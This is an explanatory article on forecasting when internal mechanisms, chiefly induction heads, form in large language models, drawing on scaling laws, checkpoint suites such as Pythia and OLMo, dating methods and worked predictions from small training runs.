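# Forecasting when internal mechanisms form in large models from the training curves of small ones

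## What does it mean to forecast a mechanism inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. As it trains, it develops internal structures, called mechanisms, that do jobs we can describe. One may copy a phrase from earlier in the document, and another may encode whether a statement is true. Forecasting a mechanism means using measurements from smaller models to predict how it will develop in a large model before that model has trained.

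Researchers hope to forecast mechanisms because a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls so regularly as models grow that developers can estimate it before a large training run. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, proposes that the structure inside models changes just as regularly, and that these changes drive the fall in loss. The evidence for this hypothesis so far comes from very small transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, note that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers study a mechanism in a finished model and then trace it back through saved copies. To forecast a mechanism, they would have to make their prediction before seeing the result. Direct evidence about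 forecasting is recent and covers only open models of up to about 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. During training, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. Each adjustment is called a step and is based on a batch of sequences.

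The loss curve plots average loss against training progress. It drops steeply at first, then more and more slowly. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A researcher can load a checkpoint years later and test it for a mechanism that nobody thought of during the run. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares this kind of work to embryology and the study of finished models to anatomy.

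Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. If h is the residual stream on entry to a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling operation, the layer does this:

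h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, which gives one score per position. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The head "attends" to a position when it gives that position most of the weight.

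Some mechanisms are circuits, small sets of attention heads and MLPs that together account for the model's behaviour on a task. Others are linear representations, information that a linear map can extract from the model's activations (the intermediate vectors it computes). Researchers look for a linear representation by training a linear model, called a linear probe, to predict that information from the activations.

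### An induction head on one sentence

The best-studied circuit centres on the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token. A model with induction heads will favour "sat" as the next word, which requires two heads in different layers.

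1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends, at every position, to the position just before. It copies the identity of that token forward. The residual stream at "sat" now holds two facts: the token here is "sat", and the token before it was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "cat". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" encodes "cat". Query and key match, the score is high, and the head attends to "sat".
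3. The value at "sat" encodes the token "sat" itself. The induction head copies it to the current position, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

Once "sat" is in place, the same three steps favour "on", then "the", so the model can repeat a whole passage. Elhage and colleagues explain that this works because the keys are shifted by one token. The circuit therefore needs two layers, because the shift has to be in the residual stream before the second head computes its keys. The one-layer models in their study used a cruder method, in which a head makes tokens more likely if they tended to go with the current pair of tokens in the training data.

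The induction rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers can therefore test for it with a random sequence repeated twice, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and they can run the same test on a model of any size. This makes the induction head a convenient first target for forecasting. It also forms early and abruptly, and Olsson and colleagues saw a small bump in the loss curve as it formed.

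### What the loss law predicts

The model for any such forecast is the scaling law for loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the final loss of each with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Both shrink as powers of their variable, so each doubling of N removes the same fraction of what is left of the size penalty.

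In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the law. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, their unrounded constants give a size penalty of 0.36 and a data penalty of 0.13, for a final loss of about 2.31. At 12 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the size penalty falls to 0.15 and the loss to about 2.10. The larger model's loss can therefore be predicted without training it, but the prediction holds only for the kind of text and tokens used in the fit.

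Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, including this law, to conclude that developers were training models that were too large on too little text. They tested this in practice by building Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and it did better across a large range of tasks. The fitting approach is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

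Even here, extrapolation is easy to get wrong. The original fit was off because the optimization stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants added to the error. At Chinchilla's scale, the faulty constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is consistent with the other two methods and with how Chinchilla was trained. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curvature in their data, so projections from the smallest models differ from projections from larger ones. Forecasts of mechanisms face both problems, usually with far fewer runs to fit.

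The law lacks three things that such a forecast needs. First, it predicts the loss only at the end of a run. Developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) on a schedule matched to the planned length of the run, so a long run has a higher loss at its 10-billionth token than a run planned to end there. Entering D = 10 billion therefore does not give the longer run's loss at that point. Second, the law predicts a single average over all text, which barely changes when a mechanism helps on only a few tokens. Barez and colleagues warn that most sudden internal changes are too small to show in the loss curve at all, and a smooth curve may even be the sum of many small jumps. Third, the formula has no term for structure, so one cannot infer from a predicted loss of 2.10 which circuits the model will have.

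### Whether, when, in what order, how strong

"Induction heads are predictable" can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A forecast of whether a mechanism will form has a yes-or-no answer. The architecture can determine that answer, as with the one-layer models above, and so can the training set-up. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found no induction heads in small models trained for 1 billion tokens on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. Such a forecast should include the length of training it covers, since a mechanism that is absent at the end of a run might still form with more training.

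A forecast of when a mechanism will form should give a number, the step or token count at which the mechanism's score first meets a stated criterion. This formation point can change with the choice of score and criterion. The forecast also needs an error bar because, in the evidence that Barez and colleagues review, runs that differ only in their random seed mostly develop at similar stages, but some differ substantially.

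Forecasting the order in which mechanisms form is a weaker claim than forecasting when they form, but it may be more reliable. If one mechanism forms before another in every small model, one can forecast the same order in a large model without predicting when either will form. The order may hold even if both times shift tenfold. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines order in this way, across models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

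Forecasting how strong a mechanism becomes means predicting a curve. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers of about 142,000 parameters on sequences from a simple random process, and tracked how accurately a linear probe could recover the correct beliefs about the process's hidden state. The probe's error fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of training steps, so there was no obvious moment of formation to forecast. In one run of 100 million steps, the error later rose again and seemed to level off. These results support the idea of smooth strengthening. Because the experiment varied training length but not model size, they don't show whether a small model's curve predicts a large one's.

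A mechanism that forms earlier can end up weaker. Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer steps but were weaker at the end of the run.

### Training clocks

A date presupposes a clock, and training has several. Researchers count optimizer steps, tokens, compute or loss. The first two are linked by

tokens = steps × batch size × context size

where batch size is the number of sequences per step and context size the number of tokens in each sequence.

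Suppose two training runs both use 2,048-token sequences, but one has batches of 1,024 sequences and the other has batches of 256. The first run processes 2,097,152 tokens per step and the second 524,288. If a mechanism forms after 2.1 billion tokens in both runs, its formation times match in tokens but differ by a factor of four in steps, because the first run is at step 1,000 and the second at step 4,000. If the mechanism instead forms at step 1,000 in both, the first run has processed 2.1 billion tokens and the second 0.52 billion.

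A finding about when a mechanism forms can reverse depending on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, smaller batches made induction heads form after more steps but fewer tokens. A claim that small batches delay induction heads is therefore incomplete without the unit of measurement.

A common approximation for training compute is 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At the same step of otherwise identical runs, a 12-billion-parameter model has therefore used about 170 times the compute of a 70-million-parameter model. If a mechanism forms at the same token count in both, it forms much later in the larger model when measured by compute.

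We can also measure training progress by loss, counting two models as equally far along when their losses are equal. Kendiukhov cites research in which loss predicts a model's abilities better than its parameter count does. But if we expect a mechanism to form at a loss of 2.5, we must still forecast the loss curve to predict when in training that will happen. Losses are also hard to compare between models with different data or tokenizers.

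### The open models that make this research possible

All of this needs checkpoints from models of several sizes, and most developers publish only the finished weights. The main exception is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained in two versions, with and without near-duplicate documents. Within a version, all sizes trained on the same data in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints. Later additions extend the suite down to 14 million parameters, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used all 154 checkpoints of that smallest model.

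Every Pythia model processes 2,097,152 tokens per training step. This makes the sizes easier to compare, although their learning rates still differ, from 0.001 in the smallest of the original models to 0.00012 in the largest. But because tokens always increase in proportion to steps, researchers cannot tell from Pythia alone whether a mechanism's formation depends on the number of steps or the number of tokens. To find out, they have to train their own models with other batch sizes.

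The other large source is OLMo, a series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *OLMo* (2024) describes the original release, which came with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. Aoyama and colleagues did not use it because induction heads have probably formed by its first checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens. Published estimates of when they form range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. In later releases, the first checkpoint comes somewhat earlier.

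| Release | First checkpoint after the untrained model | Spacing after that |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | step 1, about 2.1 million tokens | doubles up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo (original) | step 1,000, about 4 billion tokens | every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2, 7B | about 1 billion tokens | at least every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2, 1B early training | step 1,000, about 2.1 billion tokens | every 1,000 steps, for 37,000 steps |

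The figure for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes from *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). The last row is *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a rerun that Ai2 made after the official model. It starts from the same weights, but the two runs differ because training at this scale is not fully repeatable.

Even Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to date induction heads precisely. Those at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 correspond to 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so a mechanism that appears between two of them can be dated only to within a factor of about two. The spacing matters little for later mechanisms, because at 100 billion tokens a gap of 2.1 billion is an uncertainty of about 2 per cent. The OLMo checkpoints are also useful for later mechanisms. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used the early-training release,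 which reaches about 76 billion tokens, to find when linear probes could first read various properties from the model.

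## How do researchers decide when a mechanism has formed?

A mechanism often develops over several checkpoints. To decide when it formed, researchers must choose what to measure at each checkpoint and how to turn those measurements into a single point in training. For example, they might choose the point when the highest prefix-matching score in the model reaches 0.2. A forecast predicts when the chosen event will happen, so it can only be tested on data collected under the same definition.

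### Scores for induction heads

An induction head does two things on a repeated random sequence, and Olsson and colleagues test for each separately. It attends to the right earlier token, which they call prefix matching, and it raises that token's logit, which they call copying. A logit is the number a model gives each token before a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.

The prefix-matching score measures the attention. Researchers feed the model a random sequence of m tokens twice in a row and average one attention weight over the second copy:

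PS = (1/m) Σ a(i, i − m + 1), summed over i = m + 1 to 2m

where a(i, j) is the weight the head gives to position j when it is at position i. If m is 50, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11. A head that always did this would score 1. Aoyama and colleagues use m = 50 where the context is long enough, and track the best score among all the heads in the model. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times, so scores from the two studies are not strictly comparable.

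Logit attribution measures the copying. If z is the head's output before its final linear map W_O, and U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the head's direct contribution to the logits is

C = z W_O U

To calculate the score, researchers subtract the average of C, keep the positive values, and compare the boost to the correct token with the boost to the other tokens in the test sequence. The score excludes the head's indirect contributions through later layers.

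Associative recall ignores individual heads and tests whether the whole model predicts the repeated token:

accuracy = (1/m) × (number of positions in the second copy where the model's top prediction is correct)

mean rank = (1/m) Σ rank(i), summed over the same positions

where rank(i) is the place of the correct token when the model's predictions are sorted by probability. Accuracy is the coarser of the two. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model could move the correct token from last place to second at every position and still have an accuracy of zero.

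In a model of 125 million parameters, Aoyama and colleagues found that all four measures changed abruptly at around the same time, but recall accuracy rose slightly later than the others. This makes sense if a head has to outweigh the rest of the model's predictions before the correct token ranks first. The gap matters for forecasting the formation step, which their law predicts from batch size and context size alone. When they refitted the law to recall accuracy instead of the prefix-matching score, the exponent on batch size went from −0.37 to −0.59.

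The measures can give conflicting results about whether a mechanism has formed. In a model trained with batches of 512 sequences, recall accuracy suggested failure, while the mean rank improved abruptly. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated training text in which each token was independent of the last, except for a high rate of forced repetition. These models had low prefix-matching scores but did well on other measures, possibly because they copied in another way. The researchers could not explain the result.

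### Probes and interventions

For a linear representation, the usual measure is the accuracy of a linear probe. To test whether a model represents the truth of statements, for example, researchers collect its activations on statements labelled true or false and fit

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w and b are the fitted parameters, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. They then measure accuracy on statements left out of the fit, and repeat the whole procedure at each checkpoint.

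High probe accuracy shows that the information is in the activations, but as Kendiukhov explains, the model may not use it to predict the next token. Some of the accuracy may also come from the probe itself, especially if it is powerful enough to compute the property or memorize the labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks, for instance by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy is little evidence about the model. The untrained model is another useful baseline, because a probe can read some properties, such as the identity of the current token, before the model has been trained.

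To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene on its activations. In activation patching, for example, they run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to answer. To run a similar test with a probe, researchers push the activation along w and check whether the output changes accordingly. A representation can therefore have two formation points, one when a probe can first read it and another when changing it first affects the output.

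Researchers use ablation to test whether a model needs a component. Olsson and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with zeros, while holding the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed. Removing an induction head tended to undo the changes in the model's predictions that had appeared when induction heads formed. But the results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP simply because the MLP was trained with that head's usual output, or do no harm because a second head does the same job. Ablation also takes more compute in larger models, because they have more heads to remove and each run is larger. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in their small models, so their evidence that large ones form induction heads at a similar time comes mostly from scores and correlations.

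### Three ways to date the same curve

Suppose model A has a best prefix-matching score of 0.05 for its first billion training tokens. The score then rises in a straight line to 0.65 at 2 billion tokens, and more slowly to 0.80 at 10 billion, when training ends. Model B starts to improve at the same point but forms weaker induction heads. Its score rises from 0.05 to 0.35 between 1 and 2 billion tokens and ends at 0.40.

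Aoyama and colleagues date a mechanism's formation by fitting three connected straight lines to the curve, one each for the initial flat stretch, the steep rise and the plateau. The formation point is the first knot, where the first two lines meet. For both invented models, this point is at 1 billion tokens.

A fixed threshold, such as a score of 0.2, gives a different answer. Model A gains 0.6 per billion tokens during its rise, so it reaches 0.2 at 1 + (0.2 − 0.05)/0.6 = 1.25 billion tokens. Model B gains only 0.3 per billion and reaches it at 1.5 billion. A third rule is to wait for a fraction of the final score, here half. Model A then has to reach 0.40, which takes 1 + (0.40 − 0.05)/0.6 = 1.58 billion tokens, while model B has to reach only 0.20, which still takes 1.5 billion.

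| Rule | Model A (billion tokens) | Model B (billion tokens) | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First knot | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Score of 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.50 | A |
| Half the final score | 1.58 | 1.50 | B |

With a threshold of 0.5, induction heads would never count as having formed in model B. The choice of threshold can also change how similar the order in which mechanisms form is between two models.

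The first knot is the best choice for studying when a change begins, because it separates timing from eventual strength. It works well for a curve with a clear bend, but the fit returns a knot for any curve, even a smooth one like the probe errors that Farrugia-Roberts measured. The fit also needs data from well after the rise.

A fixed threshold is the only one of the three that a developer can apply during training, since each new checkpoint either meets it or doesn't. The threshold has to be higher than the score expected by chance, which depends on the context length. With four tokens to attend to, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of them a weight of 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to be clearly above chance, a score had to reach 0.72 with a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with sixteen.

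Setting the threshold at a fraction of the final score makes strong and weak mechanisms easier to compare, but the formation point then depends on when training stops. If model A trained for longer and its score rose to 0.90, its formation point would move from 1.58 to 1.67 billion tokens, even though the early part of the run was the same.

### The error from widely spaced checkpoints

These dates assume that the score is known at every moment. With Pythia's checkpoints, a researcher could measure model A at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), where it scores 0.09, and next at step 1,000 (2.10 billion), where it scores 0.65. The researcher would therefore record the score as passing 0.2 at 2.10 billion tokens instead of 1.25 billion. Using the first checkpoint that meets the threshold can make the date too late but never too early.

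Model B would get the same date, since its score also passes 0.2 between those two checkpoints. Because all the Pythia models share one checkpoint schedule, this kind of error can make the dates for different model sizes look closer together than they are. Drawing a straight line between the two readings would recover model A's date almost exactly, at 1.27 billion tokens, but only because the invented curve is straight there. A sudden jump could produce the same two readings as a gradual rise.

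Researchers who train their own models can save checkpoints more often. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 over a billion tokens, but their precision is still uneven because the token counts of neighbouring checkpoints differ by about 11 per cent just before 100 million tokens and by a factor of two just after. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, and they warn that this makes the shape of the large models' curves harder to judge. Sparse checkpoints therefore add the most uncertainty to the large models, whose behaviour the forecasts are meant to predict.

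### Finding changes without naming the mechanism

All the scores above require researchers to know what to look for, and for most of what a large model learns, they don't. Three newer methods let them look for any change in a model's internal organization and interpret it later. Researchers have used all three, the local learning coefficient, crosscoders and susceptibilities, to describe training runs. Susceptibilities have also supported a prediction.

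The **local learning coefficient**, written λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. The nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the current loss fill a volume V(ε), which shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets very small. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains λ as a number of bits, since each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is at most ε is a circle of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε shrinks the strip by a factor of only about 1.41, so λ is 0.5. A low λ thus means that many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and researchers also take it as a sign that the model's solution is simple.

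They cannot compute V(ε) for a real language model. Instead, they start from a checkpoint and take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull back towards the starting weights. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of data points and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If many directions are free, the sampler easily finds low-loss settings and the estimate is small.

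Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this estimator throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They smoothed the curve of λ̂ and took its plateaus as the boundaries between stages. They looked for what had changed in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

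| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, and λ̂ falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve later in the context |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The model converges |

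Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. During the LM2 stage, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit had begun to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before any measurable change in attention patterns or output. An attention score therefore shows when a late part of the circuit's formation happens, and preparations can begin thousands of training steps earlier.

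The theory behind λ contains something like a forecast. In Bayesian inference with n data points, the favoured solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is its loss. Suppose a more complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a λ higher by 10. The simpler solution is favoured at first, but the more complex one becomes favoured at about 117,000 data points, where 0.001n equals 10 ln n. Applying this to a language model would require knowing both solutions in advance, however, and ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory to motivate their stages, not to calculate when they occur. They have not shown that changes in λ cause changes in structure, and they expect only large changes to show up as separate stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024)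 adapts the coefficient to single attention heads, which gives a more detailed view of the same small model.

A difference between a small and a large model's λ̂ curves could also come from the sampler used to estimate λ̂. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the right step size for the sampler varies between models and even between regions of the same model's weights, and poor settings can make the estimate unreliable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that there is no theoretical guarantee that the sampler converges.

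**Susceptibilities.** These use the same kind of sampling to find out which parts of a model support which predictions. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of an attention head to a particular token in its context as

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. If changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head works against it. Baker and colleagues calculated χ for many tokens and every head in Hoogland's small model, then searched the resulting table for its main patterns of variation. The first pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in one layer and 99 per cent in the other. The induction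 circuit stood out in the second, much smaller one.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed these values across four checkpoints. They saw the induction circuit form and also found an unexpected structure that handles runs of spaces and line breaks. It developed similarly across four random seeds. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, where it reveals hundreds of patterns, though this work is still descriptive.

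Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to reweight training data. They predicted that giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit would make it form sooner, and that giving them less weight would hold it back. When they retrained the 3-million-parameter model, extra weight did speed up the circuit's formation, and reduced weight delayed or prevented it. The experiment confirmed the direction of the change, but they did not predict when the circuit would form. Their prediction also relied on patterns that Baker and colleagues had already found in a trained model of the same size.

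**Crosscoders.** A crosscoder is a separate network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on models of about 1 billion parameters. For checkpoints c with activations x_c, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

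where f holds the strength of each feature, x̂_c is the reconstruction of x_c, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. E_c and D_c are separate matrices for each checkpoint. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, so that only a few are active at a time. Because the list is shared, researchers can follow one feature through training without having to match it up between checkpoints.

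To find out when a feature matters, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "the students are". They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had 53 per cent of its effect at 1 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 2 per cent at 1 billion tokens and 68 per cent at 4 billion, so the model seems to have moved from particular word endings to more general categories.

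With three checkpoints, this only narrows the second feature's rise to between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues also chose the checkpoints, including the final one, after looking at accuracy and activations over the whole run. A forecaster would have none of this information at the start of a new run, although a crosscoder trained on a small model could suggest which features to look for in a larger one.

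## Do induction heads form at a predictable point in models of every size?

When models of different sizes are trained the same way, induction heads form at roughly the same point. The best evidence covers models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Changing the batch size or context size shifts that point substantially, and Aoyama and colleagues have fitted a formula to predict the shift. The formula works fairly well for the small training runs that supplied most of its data, but it tends to predict formation too early for larger runs.

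### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Most were small models with one to six layers, and six were "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure how much each model gained from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a sequence with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short stretch of training, then stayed there. The final gain was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model. Induction heads formed during the same stretch, which Olsson and colleagues call the phase change.

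The bump in the loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster, also came only at this point in training. To see what had changed, the researchers compared the models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. The models had become much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Both changes would be expected from a mechanism that looks for the last time the same text appeared and copies what came next.

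Later papers differ on when induction heads form because the original paper gives two ranges. Its main argument puts the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which Barez and colleagues quote, while its description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion, which Aoyama and colleagues quote. The second range is more precise because the researchers saved the small models about every 50 million tokens.

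Snapshots of the full-scale models are available only at each doubling of the number of training steps. For the four smaller ones, the relevant snapshots are at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. Induction heads could therefore form almost twice as late in one model as in another without the snapshots showing the difference. The full-scale models also all processed the same number of tokens per step until 2.1 billion tokens, so they cannot show whether formation depends on steps or tokens. Each model was trained only once.

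Olsson and colleagues also changed the date on purpose. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the previous token, which is why the circuit normally takes two layers. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the previous position's key into the current one:

k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

where k_j is the key at position j and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. With this change, a one-layer model went through the phase change, and a two-layer model did so earlier than its unmodified counterpart. The date therefore depends on how hard the circuit is to build, as well as on the training text.

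### A formula for the date

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that induction heads formed after anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens, and that this point varied with batch size. To explain that spread, Aoyama and colleagues later trained GPT-2-architecture models in three sizes: 50 million parameters with 2 layers, 125 million with 12 layers, and 350 million with 24 layers. Every run used 1 billion tokens of English web text.

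Trying every combination of settings would have cost too much, so they varied one at a time. They held the context size at 1,024 tokens while changing the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, then held the batch size at 16 while changing the context size from 4 to 2,048. They dated each run by the first knot in its prefix-matching curve, the point where the initial flat stretch ends. After dropping the runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where no induction heads formed, they had 29 of their own runs. They added six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted all 35 with

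ln U = α + β ln B + γ ln C + θ ln M

where U is the step at which induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size, C is the context size and M is the number of parameters. The estimate of θ was −0.003, with a p-value of 0.97, so they dropped model size and refitted. The result was

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by B × C, the number of tokens per step, gives the formation point in tokens:

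N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Induction heads would always form after the same number of tokens if both exponents in the first formula were 1, and at the same step if both were 0. The fitted exponents are in between. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before induction heads form by 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. Doubling the context size cuts the steps by 35 per cent and raises the tokens by 30 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the number of updates and their quality, since the model learns more from an update based on more tokens, though not proportionally more.

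The formula describes only when the rise begins. Aoyama and colleagues call a change in that starting point "shifting" and a change in the steepness of the rise "slanting". Changing the batch size shifted the curve but had no clear effect on its slope. Shortening the context delayed the rise and made it less steep. With batch size and context length fixed, increasing only the number of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens made the rise steeper but had no significant effect on when it began. That comparison covered only seven settings, so a moderate effect on the starting point could easily have gone unnoticed.

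### Does model size really not matter?

The estimate of θ is near zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. At the ends of that range, a model 100 times larger would form induction heads about 1.8 times earlier or later. By contrast, batch size and context size moved the formation step by a factor of 25 in the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with different random seeds. Model size therefore has at most a minor influence within the range they studied. For a model 10,000 times larger, the same interval would allow formation about three times earlier or later.

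All the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from the Pythia models, and two features of the suite could hide an effect of size. The models share a checkpoint schedule, which can make the times at which induction heads form look alike. The larger models also have lower learning rates. If larger models form induction heads sooner but lower learning rates delay them, the two effects could cancel out.

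A closer look at two of these models does support the claim. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) tracked the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters through 22 checkpoints each. The heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the first half of the induction circuit, developed at the same time in both models. Their score was close to zero for the first 0.5 billion tokens, 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. But the larger model is only about 2.6 times the size of the smaller, and both saw the same text in the same order.

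### Two worked predictions

The first case is a small run with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. The constant e^13.26 is about 573,800, so

U = 573,800 / (16^0.37 × 1,024^0.62) = 573,800 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800 steps

N = 2,800 × 16 × 1,024 ≈ 46 million tokens

Aoyama and colleagues trained this configuration with three random seeds. On average, induction heads began to form at about step 3,200, or 53 million tokens, so the formula's prediction was 13 per cent too early.

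The second case is Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

U = 573,800 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) = 573,800 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390 steps

N = 390 × 2,097,152 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

Li cites earlier work that dates induction in the Pythia models to about 2 billion tokens, roughly 2.5 times the prediction. Much of this gap could come from how researchers date the change. The first knot marks where the rise starts, while some researchers may wait for a clearly high score. If the rise came soon after step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), they would date it to Pythia's next checkpoint, at 2.10 billion.

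The induction scores at step 512 determine how much of the gap this explains. If they had already risen slightly by then, a fitted knot could fall near 0.82 billion tokens, and both dates would describe the same curve. If they were still flat, the rise began after 1.07 billion tokens, and the formula's prediction is too early by a factor of at least 1.3. Li's measurements can't distinguish these cases. They show that the previous-token heads were partly formed at step 512, but they only show that induction followed somewhere between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

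The choice of induction score makes less difference. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to their three other scores, and for Pythia these fits give between 0.68 and 0.95 billion tokens.

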